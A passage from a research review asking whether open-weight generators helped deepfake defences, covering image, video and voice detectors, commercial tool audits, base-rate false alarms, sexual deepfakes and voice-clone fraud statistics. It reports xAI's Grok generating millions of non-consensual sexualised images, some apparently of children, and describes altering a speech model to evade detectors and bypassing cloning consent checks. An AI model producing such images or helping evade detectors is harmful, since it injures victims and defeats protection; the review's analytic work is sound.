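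When a new group of generators arrived, the standard update added 16,000 fakes from the group and as many genuine images, then retrained the detector on everything collected so far. Pellegrini and colleagues also tried keeping all the newest images, half of those from the previous update, a third of those from the one before that, and so on. On average, this used 43% of the computation of full retraining, and the AUC on the next generators was only 0.009 lower. An organisation that can collect samples can therefore keep a detector up to date without retraining it on all the data each time.

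Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*. They ran more than 600 simulations in which small detectors learned from six datasets in chronological order, from 2018 to 2024. The detectors could retain much of what they had learned, but their AUC on later datasets was close to 0.5, which is chance level. Fontana and colleagues proposed that each generator leaves a unique signature, so training on one does not help detect fakes from the next.

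Pellegrini and colleagues tested detectors on only the next four generators, whereas Fontana and colleagues averaged results over every later dataset, so a detector trained only on face swaps from 2018 had to recognise whole images from Stable Diffusion in 2023. Fontana and colleagues also chose detectors small enough to run on most phones. Their results show that a small detector can fail completely when the type of forgery changes, but AI-GenBench and *Community Forensics* both show that some of what a detector learns carries over between generators.

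### How few new samples are enough

AI-GenBench stops at 2024, and the drop on more recent generators can be far larger. In *Harnessing CLIP and DINO*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a detector, UCF-Net, on 2.2 million images from public datasets of genuine and forged faces. The detector caught only 8.62% of the faces made by eight recent generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and xAI's Grok Imagine.

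The researchers then trained UCF-Net a little more on fakes from each of the eight generators and an equal number of genuine images. With 10 fakes per generator, it caught 96.22% of the remaining fakes, and with 100 it caught 99.57%. The fakes came largely from public galleries and prompt-sharing sites. Defenders could therefore collect the fakes they needed from closed generators without having the weights, though they would have to do some searching and checking.

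All the test images behind these percentages were fake, so a detector that called everything fake would have scored 100%. With five samples per generator, SPSL, an older detector in the same study, caught slightly more of the fakes than UCF-Net (94.62% against 94.47%). But when Zou and colleagues added genuine images, SPSL was worse at separating them from the fakes, with an AUC of only 0.83 against UCF-Net's 0.91. With 100 samples per generator, UCF-Net's AUC reached 0.988, so it had learned to tell genuine images from fakes.

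It is less clear what the detector had learned. The genuine images came from older face datasets, while the researchers collected and cropped the new fakes themselves, so the detector may have picked up differences between the collections as well as traces of the generators. The test also used the same eight generators as the extra training. It shows that defenders can learn to detect a generator's fakes once they have samples, but not whether the detector would work on a generator missing from its training.

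One of the eight generators, Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, has public weights. Before the extra training, the six detectors in the study caught an average of 18% of its images, compared with 21% across all eight. Public weights did not make its images easier to detect for tools whose builders had not used those weights.

### What would separate openness from age and quality

Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection*, found that commercial chatbots threatened detectors more than open models did, because the chatbots were easier to use and their output was more realistic. This fits the video results, where closed generators also made better output. The finding suggests that quality and convenience can matter more than access to weights, but it does not show that closing a model makes its images harder to detect.

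A fair test would match open and closed generators on release date, architecture and image quality, give them the same prompts and save the images the same way. It would also train detectors on equal numbers of images from each. If the open generators were still easier to detect, age and quality could not be the reason. Such matching is difficult because developers of closed models often keep the architecture secret.

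Developers sometimes publish the weights of a model that they previously offered only as a service, which allows a better comparison. Researchers could save a set of the model's images before the release, then test the best available detectors on them before the release and again a year after it. They would also need to do the same with a similar model that stayed closed, since detectors improve anyway. Suppose recall rises from 60% to 85% for the released model and from 60% to 75% for the closed one. Fifteen points of the improvement would probably have happened without the release, leaving 10 that might be due to openness.

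The best-controlled experiment would give one team the weights of an open generator and another team only an interface that returned finished images from the same generator. Both teams would have the same budget and time to build a detector, and the organisers would test the detectors on images neither team had seen. The generator's age, quality and architecture would be the same for both teams, so any difference in accuracy would come from access to the weights.

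The closest existing evidence comes from Rajan and colleagues, who compared detectors trained on reconstructed photographs, which require the autoencoder's weights, with detectors trained on ordinary fakes, which can be generated through an interface. Reconstructions had a large advantage when training sets were small, but it almost disappeared when they were large. This suggests that weights help most in the first days after a new generator appears, when samples are scarce, and that an interface provides most of the same benefit once defenders have collected enough images.

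## Have image and video detectors reduced harm from deepfakes?

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI has generated or altered, usually so that a real person appears to do something they never did. A detector can reduce the harm only if it works on the deepfakes people encounter and someone acts on its results. Images and videos that circulate online are harder to judge than the images researchers generate for their own tests, because people crop, caption and screenshot them, social networks compress them, and often nobody knows which generator they came from.

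### Detectors on fakes from social media

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tests detectors on 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio collected during 2024 from social media and from users of a detection platform. The AUC of leading open-source detectors, whose code and weights are public, was 45% lower for images and 50% lower for video than on earlier benchmarks, and audio detectors did about as badly. A 50% drop from a near-perfect AUC leaves a detector no better than guessing.

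In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) list the best scores from that study beside those of a detector made by their own company, BitMind.

| Detector | AUC, images | AUC, video |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-source detector, unmodified | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Best open-source detector, fine-tuned on part of the collection | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Best commercial detector in the original study | 0.90 | 0.79 |
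| BitMind's detector, April 2026 | 0.915 | 0.822 |

The best commercial detectors correctly classified 82% of the images and 78% of the videos, and none reached 90%. Forensic analysts did better. BitMind's scores are slightly higher than the commercial ones, but the comparison favours BitMind because it had at least another year after the original study came out in March 2025 to learn from the generators of 2024.

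Fine-tuning on circulating fakes raised the best open-source video detector's score from 0.63 to 0.82, slightly above that of the best commercial detector. Much of its earlier weakness came from a lack of recent examples, which the researchers supplied by collecting fakes, without needing any generator's weights. Fine-tuning helped less with images, where commercial detectors kept a large lead.

### What commercial tools get wrong

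Commercial tools vary widely in quality. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested nine of them on 232 images from a database of political deepfakes, which also includes genuine pictures that people wrongly called fake. Four tools had AUCs between 0.94 and 0.96, while the best of twelve academic detectors reached 0.75. Four other commercial tools were less than 65% accurate, although several companies in the market advertise 98% or 99%. Three detectors from a US defence research programme did worse than most of the academic ones, and one missed more than 99% of the fake images. Lin and colleagues suspect that nobody updated these detectors after the programme ended.

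Accuracy was a poor guide in this test because about 200 of the 232 images were fake. A program that called every image fake would have been 86% accurate, and only four of the nine commercial tools did better. None of the three tools tested on video beat the 82% that the same approach would have scored there. Incode, a tool designed for identity checks, was 91% accurate on the images it accepted, but its AUC was 0.53, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

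On video, the tools failed in opposite ways. The published percentages imply that a tool called AI or Not caught 83% of the fake videos but also flagged 19 of the 32 genuine ones. Hive flagged only three genuine videos but missed 66% of the fakes. (The paper's text describes Hive's figure as a tendency to call real videos fake, but the column records fakes that a tool accepted as genuine.)

GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had the highest AUCs in the study, 0.97 for images and 0.85 for video. Lin and colleagues point out that such models can search the web for evidence. That would help with a political fake that fact-checkers have already exposed, but not with one that is new or circulates privately. On VendorBench-100, Deshmukh and colleagues' test of 100 images, an OpenAI model had an AUC of only 0.62. Those images were probably harder to look up, though they were also chosen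 to be hard to judge.

VendorBench-100 (July 2026) tested five commercial detectors and also found large differences between them. Neural Defend's tool caught 99% of the fakes and wrongly flagged three of the 21 genuine images. Reality Defender's caught 84% and wrongly flagged two. TruthScan, Hive and Sightengine flagged no genuine images but caught only 35%, 30% and 25% of the fakes.

Hive's AUC in the same test was 0.90, so its scores separated real from fake fairly well, but its default threshold was too strict. A customer could lower the threshold, though choosing a better one requires recent images already known to be real or fake. Lin and colleagues note that people who need a detector seldom have such images.

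Some of the strongest results come from companies testing their own products. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 1B*, report accuracy between 97.4% and 99.99% on seven public datasets. All four authors disclose that they work for Neural Defend, and they say they cannot independently verify the company's statement that the detector was never trained on those datasets. One of them has the same name as the first author of VendorBench-100, which ranked Neural Defend first and lists only university affiliations for its authors. If this is the same person, that ranking is not independent either.

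### Detectors that keep learning

BitMind tries to keep its detector current through an ongoing contest on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in cryptocurrency. Some contestants submit fakes and earn more when their fakes fool the current detectors. Others submit detectors, and only the contestant with the best one in each round earns a reward. BitMind then fine-tunes and extends the winning design for its own product. Fakes from a new generator can enter the contest within hours of its release.

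Miyachi and Uys measured the effect by testing three dated versions of BitMind's detector on the same images, which came from generators the oldest version had not been trained on. The AUC rose from 0.842 for the November 2025 version to 0.891 for the January 2026 version and 0.902 for the April version. On video, three versions from about the same dates scored 0.864, 0.904 and 0.936. The later versions had trained on other output from these generators, so the gains show how far BitMind caught up after the generators appeared. The versions may also differ in design, so newer training data may not explain the whole gain.

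Without updates, the April version still caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos that contestants generated in late June and early July. Those items were all fake, so the test cannot show whether the detector had started flagging more genuine material.

*OpenFake* (Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues, 2025) describes a public version of the same idea, called OpenFake Arena. A player receives a written description and makes a matching image with any generator or editing program. A separate model checks that the image fits the description, which keeps out irrelevant submissions. If the detector then classifies the image as real, the player scores a point and the image joins the dataset. The researchers periodically retrain the detector on this dataset.

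The original dataset, before players added to it, greatly improved detection. It contains three million real images and 963,000 fakes from recent generators, both open and closed. The researchers trained a detector on it and tested it on 1,057 genuine images and 163 fakes that had appeared on social media around the 2025 Canadian election. The detector caught 86.5% of the fakes and flagged 2.4% of the genuine images. A detector of the same design caught only 4.3% of the fakes when trained on the older GenImage collection. The test may be easier than real use, because the researchers labelled the images by hand and left out those they were unsure about.

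These results do not measure what retraining on players' images added. Miyachi and Uys therefore provide better evidence that a continuing contest improves a detector, even though they were testing their own product. The Arena also lets anyone upload an image and get an immediate verdict, according to *Unmasking deepfakes with AI*, an article from Mila, the Quebec research institute where several of the researchers work. This helps people check suspicious pictures, but it also lets people who make fakes find out whether the detector will catch a new one.

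OpenFake shows one practical advantage of open generators, which is that their images often carry fewer restrictions. Several closed providers forbid customers to use their output to build competing products, so the OpenFake images from those providers carry a non-commercial licence. Academics can train on them freely, but a company that wants to sell a detector may not be able to.

### What happens when fakes are rare

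As with news articles, scanning images and video on upload can produce more false alarms than detected fakes, because most of what people post is genuine. Suppose a platform checks 100,000 items, of which 100 are fake, using a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector catches 90 fakes but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine items, so fewer than 2% of the items it flags are fake.

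The table applies the same calculation to published results.

| Detector and test | Fakes caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| OpenFake detector, social media images | 87 | 2,398 | 3.5% |
| BitMind, Deepfake-Eval-2024 images | 58 | 999 | 5.5% |
| BitMind, Deepfake-Eval-2024 video | 24 | 999 | 2.3% |
| Neural Defend, newer version of OpenFake | 95 | 180 | 35% |

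In the OpenFake team's own test, about 85% of the images flagged as fake were fake. The share falls to 3.5% in the table only because fakes are much rarer there. BitMind's figures use a stricter threshold, which flags 1% of genuine items and misses three-quarters of the fake videos.

Neural Defend reports a false positive rate of 0.18% on this collection, which would be good enough for some uses if it held up elsewhere. But in VendorBench-100, its tool flagged three of the 21 genuine images, or 14%. That test was small and deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary uploads could be anywhere between the two figures.

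In this example, a detector with 90% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its flags to be right. Small audits cannot establish a rate that low. Lin and colleagues used 32 genuine images, and a tool that wrongly flags 9% of genuine images would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 32.

Such a detector should not delete posts automatically, but it can help people who check its results. In the example, reviewers would look at 5,085 items instead of 100,000 and still see 90 of the 100 fakes. Detectors are also more useful where fakes are common. If one in twenty people applying for an account used a deepfake, nearly half the applications the same detector flagged would involve deepfakes. A false alarm might only mean asking an honest applicant for a second document.

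### Who uses detectors, and has anything changed?

Newsrooms, investigators and identity-checking companies use detectors, but there is little public evidence on whether this reduces harm. TrueMedia.org, the platform whose users supplied part of Deepfake-Eval-2024, offered free detection to journalists and fact-checkers during the 2024 elections and closed in January 2025. Its dataset shows what people submitted, but to know whether the service reduced harm, researchers would need to follow what newsrooms did with the verdicts and whether fewer people then believed or shared the fakes.

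Investigators of child abuse have a clearer use for detectors. In September 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that the US Department of Homeland Security had contracted Hive to help distinguish AI-generated abuse images from photographs of real children. Investigators with too many images to examine could then prioritize cases where a child might be in danger. A detector that missed many fakes would still save them some time, but mistaking a real photograph for a fake could delay the search for a victim. The report described a trial, so the number of victims the software had helped to find was not yet known.

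In at least one court case, a judge caught a deepfake without a detector. In September 2025, Victoria Kolakowski, a California judge, dismissed the housing dispute *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness. According to NBC News, she became suspicious because the witness spoke in a monotone and kept repeating the same expressions. Better fakes will not have such obvious faults. In a survey by Livernoche and colleagues, people recognised as fake only 49% of images from Imagen 3, a closed Google generator from 2024.

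Practical obstacles also limit adoption. Open-source detectors often need different software and prepare images in different ways, which makes them hard to install and compare. *DetectZoo* (2026) addresses this with a single package containing 61 detectors for text, audio and images. Commercial tools are easier to connect to, but not all are fast enough to check a post before it appears. In VendorBench-100, Neural Defend's service took an average of 0.2 seconds per image, while Reality Defender's took 22 seconds.

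Detection can even mislead people if platforms use it to label posts. Lin and colleagues warn that users may assume unlabeled pictures are genuine. If a platform's detector missed two-thirds of fake videos, those videos would carry no label, and users might take them as genuine too.

### Sexual deepfakes

Detectors can do little about sexual images of real people made without their consent, because the harm does not depend on anyone being deceived. A victim can suffer humiliation, harassment or blackmail even when everyone knows the picture is fake. A label saying "AI-generated" leaves the picture in circulation. Useful defences have to stop people from making these images or remove them afterwards, and open models make it much harder to stop people from making them.

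In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for modified image models, and found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of open models designed to depict particular people. Users had downloaded these variants nearly 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of the variants depicted women, including Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and many descriptions indicated a sexual purpose. Making a variant could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

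Most of the variants were LoRAs. This is direct evidence about openness, because people can only make and run a LoRA with access to the base model's weights. Download counts don't measure how many images people made or how many were sexual. But a person can make any number of images from a single download, and no company sees them being made.

Offenders use the same technology to make sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove such material, reported in October 2023 that offenders were running open image models on their own computers. It had found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in one month, though only some of them broke British law. In 2025 it found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, compared with 13 in 2024. The foundation's searches do not cover everything in circulation, but a change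 in its methods is unlikely to explain most of an increase that large.

#### Removing images

Hash matching is the main technical defence against the spread of sexual images. A program reduces an image to a short code, called a hash, and platforms compare the hashes of new uploads with those of images they have agreed to block. Many of these hashes change little when someone resizes or compresses the picture, so they can still identify an altered copy. StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, lets adults create the hash on their own device and share it with participating platforms without uploading the image.

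StopNCII opened in December 2021, eight months before the public release of Stable Diffusion, because victims already needed help with real photographs. It uses hash matching, which only recognises pictures that someone has already reported, so it can limit their spread without reducing the number of new ones. A person with a generator can make a new picture of the same victim in seconds, and its hash will not be on any list.

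Legislation has been slower. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process, almost four years after Stable Diffusion's release and more than two and a half years after the Internet Watch Foundation's first report. The law covers deepfakes from both open and closed models, but victims have to find an image and request its removal before platforms must act. The removal requirement also doesn't cover copies that people keep on their own computers.

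#### Removing models

Sites that host models can act earlier by removing variants designed to depict real people. Both Civitai and Hugging Face already had rules against sexual deepfakes when Hawkins and colleagues found the 35,000 variants. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models made to depict real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

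Civitai's ban probably still helped, because it made the models harder for casual users to find. But it could not affect files that people had already downloaded, which were enough to restock another site. A hosting site therefore has much less power over a model than the developer of a closed service does.

### The Grok case

A closed service can also produce sexual deepfakes on a large scale. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, xAI's Grok, to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Grok often produced the images and posted them as public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

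People could tell these images were fake without a detector because Grok had posted them under its own name. Users needed no powerful computer, LoRA or technical knowledge to make them. A closed generator is therefore not necessarily safe, and some of the harm that open models cause might occur anyway through closed services with weak safeguards.

But once the abuse became a public scandal, the company could change Grok for every user. On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images in replies to Grok. Five days later, it said Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Regulators also had a company they could pressure, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the service.

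The restrictions did not fully work. Reuters reported in February that Grok still produced sexualised images in response to most of its reporters' test requests, even when the reporters said the person had not consented. But X and xAI could keep tightening the restrictions, and governments could penalise them if they didn't. No company can do the same for the image models behind the variants on Civitai, because every user already has a copy.

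## Have open voice models led to defences that stop voice-clone fraud?

In voice-clone fraud, a criminal uses synthetic speech to pose as someone the victim trusts, such as a grandchild or a chief executive, or as a customer when phoning a bank. The fraud works only if a person or the bank's software accepts the voice as genuine, so a detector could prevent it if the warning comes before the money is transferred. A bank could also prevent it without analysing the voice, by holding a suspicious payment for a day.

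Detectors existed before the first well-known case of voice-clone fraud, but they did not prevent it. ASVspoof, a series of research contests in detecting fake speech, began in 2015. In March 2019, according to the Wall Street Journal, the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to criminals after a call from someone who sounded like his superior at the German parent company. The company's insurer believed that the caller had used AI to copy the voice.

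### How a speech model copies a voice

In many text-to-speech systems, an acoustic model turns text into a mel spectrogram, a chart of the speech's energy at each frequency over time. A vocoder then turns the chart into a sound wave. *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2026) studies this two-stage design in F5-TTS, an open-weight model from 2024.

F5-TTS learned to copy voices by filling gaps in recordings. During training, its developers hid part of a recording's spectrogram and gave the model the rest, along with the full transcript. The model started with random noise in the gap and changed it step by step into speech that fitted the words and the surrounding voice. To clone someone's voice, a user supplies a clip of a few seconds, its transcript and a new sentence. The audio for the new sentence is now the gap, and the model fills it in the same voice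 without needing to be retrained.

Microsoft's VibeVoice instead uses a language model to follow the dialogue and a second component to produce the sound, for up to 90 minutes and four speakers. Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. It keeps the words of a recording but replaces the voice, so a criminal can speak the lines and sound like someone else.

### How a detector recognises synthetic speech

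Wan Lin, Li Wang and colleagues describe a typical recent detector in *Teffic-Audio* (2026). An encoder turns each short moment of a recording into a list of numbers. A second component combines these lists into one for the whole recording, giving some moments more weight than others. A classifier then uses the combined list to estimate the probability that the speech is fake. During training, the program compares this estimate with the correct answer and adjusts all three parts to reduce the error.

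Speech researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when it is set to miss the same percentage of fakes as it wrongly flags of genuine recordings. The detector Teffic-Audio had an equal error rate of 1.5% across 14 test sets, the lowest of the 28 systems on a public leaderboard.

Its encoder began as w2v-BERT 2.0, an open model from Meta trained on unlabelled recordings. To compare encoders of similar size, the team cut theirs from 24 layers to four. The shortened detector had an error rate of 3.3%, against 9.4% for one built on WavLM Base, another open speech encoder. As with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2, defenders gained from an open model that was not a generator.

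### What open generators contribute

Detectors still need examples of fake speech, and open generators supply many of them. To make *MLAAD*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2024) started with a collection of genuine recordings, mainly audiobooks, speeches and interviews. For each combination of speech model and language, they took 1,000 passages, translated the text if necessary and generated a synthetic reading of each. If a model could imitate different speakers, they gave it a randomly chosen genuine recording to copy. The models came from Hugging Face and Coqui, a company that published speech models.

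The first version, in January 2024, contained speech from 21 models. The eleventh, in September 2026, contains 1,154 hours of speech from 205 models in 54 languages. The researchers added 65 of those models after January 2026. Collecting this much speech from closed services would have meant paying each provider and accepting its terms.

It is less clear how much this growth has improved detection. Müller and colleagues have tested only the first version of MLAAD as training data, comparing it with three other datasets by using three detectors and eight test sets. Training on MLAAD gave the best result on four test sets, and training on ASVspoof 2019 gave the best result on the other four. One detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 was 51% accurate on the WaveFake test set, about the same as guessing. They expect later versions of MLAAD to do better, but have not repeated the test. Teffic-Audio's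 training data included a version of MLAAD with 58 models, but also 13 other collections of fakes, so its results cannot show how much MLAAD helped.

ASVspoof 5, the 2024 edition of the contest, obtained its fakes differently. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) report in *ASVspoof 5* that volunteers supplied genuine speech and outside contributors supplied attacks. The contributors tested their fakes against stand-in detectors, and some altered them to mislead a detector. According to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), the training data contain fakes from eight text-to-speech systems, the development data from eight other speech systems, and the final test from 16 attacks. The organisers also compressed recordings in various ways to imitate transmission and storage.

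Under this arrangement, a developer can contribute recordings without publishing the model, much as OpenAI published GPT-2's output before releasing the largest version. But contests held every few years cannot cover new systems as quickly as a team that downloads each one.

Open weights also let researchers study how a generator might evade detection. The *Tracing* study changed the acoustic model in F5-TTS and left the rest of the pipeline alone. Existing detectors made more errors on the changed model's speech. The researchers then retrained a detector on genuine recordings paired with versions resynthesised by the changed model. The retrained detector recognised the resynthesised speech as well as speech from the original F5-TTS. These pairs resemble the matched photographs and reconstructions that helped image detectors. But criminals can also change an open speech model, without disclosing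 it.

### Error rates on familiar fakes, new fakes and phone calls

The table gives equal error rates from the *Teffic-Audio* comparison. XLSR+SLS and AASIST are older detectors trained mainly on ASVspoof 2019. DF Arena 1B is the highest-ranked detector with an open licence.

| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2021, phone and internet calls | In-the-Wild, 2022 | ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
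| Teffic-Audio | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| DF Arena 1B | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| XLSR+SLS | 0.2% | 2.9% | 7.5% | 18.8% |
| AASIST | 0.8% | 11.5% | 43.0% | 35.5% |

XLSR+SLS makes almost no errors on the collection it was built for, but its error rate on ASVspoof 5 is about 80 times as high. Teffic-Audio does well on both, partly because its training data included the official training sets of several of the benchmarks. In-the-Wild was not among them, so the detector's 1.3% error rate there is better evidence that it works on unfamiliar recordings. In-the-Wild contains clips of politicians and celebrities that circulated before 2022, and its fakes were made with much older systems than those available to criminals now.

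Phone calls make detection harder. The 2021 test used much the same speech systems as the 2019 one, but its organisers sent the recordings over phone lines and internet calls. The four detectors' error rates rose by factors of four to 14. An ordinary phone line carries only a narrow band of frequencies, and compression and lost data can remove more traces of the generator.

Teffic-Audio's developers imitated such damage during training by filtering recordings, adding noise and echoes, dropping short pieces and applying the compression that phone networks and messaging services use. This cut the error rate from 8.0% to 2.0% on the 2021 call test and from 13.6% to 1.4% on ASVspoof 5. The collection of fakes stayed the same, so this improvement, like image detectors' gain from compressed training images, did not depend on another open generator.

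The best detectors may not be available to everyone. The top seven systems on the leaderboard have proprietary licences, including Teffic-Audio, even though its developers trained it entirely on open data. DF Arena 1B came eighth, with an error rate of 9.5% across all the test sets combined.

#### Choosing a threshold

A bank has to choose a detector's threshold before it knows which callers are genuine, whereas researchers can calculate the equal error rate afterwards from labelled recordings. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026) measured the effect of this difference by setting a detector's threshold on ASVspoof 2019 and applying it unchanged to In-the-Wild. The detector's equal error rate on In-the-Wild was 11.2%, but at the fixed threshold it wrongly flagged 78.7% of genuine recordings.

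The study also reports the half total error rate, the average of the share of genuine recordings flagged and the share of fakes missed:

39.5% = (78.7% + share of fakes missed) ÷ 2

The detector therefore missed only about 0.3% of fakes, but only because it classified most recordings as fake. A bank that used this setting would wrongly challenge nearly four out of five genuine callers. Since cloned voices are rare among ordinary calls, most of the callers it challenged would be genuine.

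#### Newer speech systems

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested detectors on eight recent speech synthesis systems whose output was not in their training data. Performance fell sharply, especially on systems that leave different traces from those left by older vocoders. The researchers point out that criminals can choose a system missing from public training sets, or combine several systems.

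*Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) found that three standard benchmarks, including Deepfake-Eval-2024, contained no speech from the new text-to-speech designs of 2024 and 2025. Most research had also used neutral reading voices, although newer systems can produce laughter, sighs and whispers. A fraudulent call from a supposed relative in distress is unlikely to use a neutral reading voice. Most detectors are also built for complete recordings, while someone on a call needs a warning during the conversation.

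### Did withholding a voice model delay anything?

In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. The company had developed it in late 2022 and let only a small group of partners use it to clone voices. These partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. OpenAI also urged banks to stop authenticating customers by voice. A year later, TechCrunch reported that the model was still unavailable to the public.

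People could already clone voices with other systems. Coqui had released the weights of XTTS-v2 in November 2023 and said it needed a six-second clip. ElevenLabs, a closed commercial service, had offered cloning since January 2023, and Vice reported within weeks that people were using it to make celebrities appear to read hateful messages. Outsiders could not properly compare Voice Engine with these systems, so the claim that they had similar ability is only a rough judgement. But OpenAI's decision probably prevented little abuse, because criminals had other ways to clone a voice from a short clip.

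Withholding the model probably did little to delay detection either. The first version of MLAAD appeared ten weeks before OpenAI's announcement and covered 21 other models. SONAR, a test collection from 2024, includes speech from OpenAI's text-to-speech service and from models whose developers never published the weights. Teffic-Audio had an error rate of 0.3% on SONAR, although it was trained only on open data. Detector builders could learn a good deal about withheld systems from available ones, as they could with commercial image generators whose output resembles that of open models.

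#### The withdrawal of VibeVoice

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 and removed its text-to-speech code 11 days later. In a notice on the project's page, Microsoft (2025) said it had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose, but did not say what they had done or whether any of it was fraud. A group of users had already published a copy of the code, and their version now lets people adapt the model to a new voice.

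Microsoft learned of VibeVoice's misuse in less than two weeks, and withdrawing the model could not undo its release. The case is weak evidence about whether defences came sooner, because Microsoft did not say what the misuse was. A detector that recognised the model's speech might not have protected the people VibeVoice's users targeted.

In December 2025, Microsoft released a smaller VibeVoice model for live speech. It supplied a choice of prepared voices in encoded form and asked anyone who wanted another voice to contact the company. Microsoft said this was partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes. This compromise between open and closed release lets researchers generate samples for a detector without giving them a ready way to copy a stranger's voice. The samples contain only a few voices, so a detector trained on them would also need testing on other speakers.

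### Cloning through commercial services

Criminals don't need to run an open model if a commercial service will clone a voice without checking who owns it. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* examined services from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. An investigator tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required users to tick a box or otherwise state that they had the right to clone the voice.

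Descript asked for a recorded statement of consent, but Consumer Reports found this easy to bypass. Resemble AI's safeguards were also better than a ticked box, but not reliable. In later testimony to the US Senate, Consumer Reports criticised services for failing to collect identifying information from customers or make them read a consent script.

The check covered what happens before a service produces a clone. It did not measure whether companies later detect misuse and close accounts, which they can do because the speech passes through their systems. In January 2024, ElevenLabs suspended an account that someone had used to imitate President Joe Biden in calls to voters in New Hampshire, Bloomberg reported, but the calls had already gone out.

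If commercial services introduced stricter checks, open models would become more attractive to criminals, and the marginal harm of open release would grow.

### What the fraud figures count

Official statistics give no reliable total for voice-clone fraud. Victims often don't know whether a voice was synthetic, and agencies usually classify a fraud by the story the criminal told. The closest figures for 2025 cover very different things.

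| Source | Loss in 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, "distress" scams | Over $5 million | Fake emergencies involving relatives, with cloned voices |
| FBI, business email compromise involving AI | $30 million | Fraudulent payment requests, including AI-written emails and cloned voices |
| FBI, all complaints mentioning AI | $893 million | Any reported use of AI |
| FTC, imposter scams | $3.5 billion | Impersonation by any method |
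| UK Finance, bank or police impersonation | £55.5 million | Payments that victims made to impersonators |
| UK Finance, telephone banking fraud | £7.9 million | Criminals moving money from accounts by phone |

The first three figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the agency's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Only the figure for distress scams comes close to measuring voice cloning alone. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million, and that category includes fake chat messages and videos as well as voices. The AI figure for business email compromise is about 1% of all reported losses from that crime, but the FBI does not separate calls from emails.

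The true losses are probably higher. In testimony to Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cited a study in which only 4.8% of fraud victims had complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau. If victims of distress scams reported at the same rate, and those who didn't report lost as much on average, $5 million in reported losses would mean about $100 million in total. People may be more likely to report large losses, which would make this estimate too high. The FBI's breakdown for victims over 60 has no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so it cannot show a trend either.

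The FTC (2026) found that reported losses to imposter scams had almost tripled since 2020. This is weak evidence about cloning, because the total includes approaches by text, email, social media and search engines, and a caller can impersonate a bank without cloning a voice. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) notes that fraudsters posed as relatives long before the technology existed. An executive at Pindrop, which sells voice-fraud detection, told Axios that the pace and believability of such calls had fundamentally changed. Pindrop sees many calls and may be right, but it benefits from concern about voice fraud, so an independent count would be better evidence.

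Losses from some types of impersonation fraud fell in Britain. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, puts losses at £55.5 million for bank and police impersonation and £36.9 million for other impersonation, both the lowest since 2020. Losses from fraud in which criminals pose as a company's chief executive fell to £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021. These figures do not separate synthetic voices from real ones. Voice cloning could have become more common even as total losses fell, but it did not cause an overall rise in these losses.

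### Defences on the call

The FTC announced a Voice Cloning Challenge in November 2023 to encourage new defences. Its winners, chosen in April 2024, show how differently defences can depend on open models:

- AI Detect, from the company OmniSpeech, looks for differences between human and synthetic speech. Like other detectors, it needs samples from generators but not necessarily their weights.
- DeFake, from Ning Zhang at Washington University in St. Louis, adds small distortions to a recording before its owner publishes it, so that cloning models copy the voice badly. Someone designing such distortions benefits directly from weights, which make it possible to calculate how each change affects a model.
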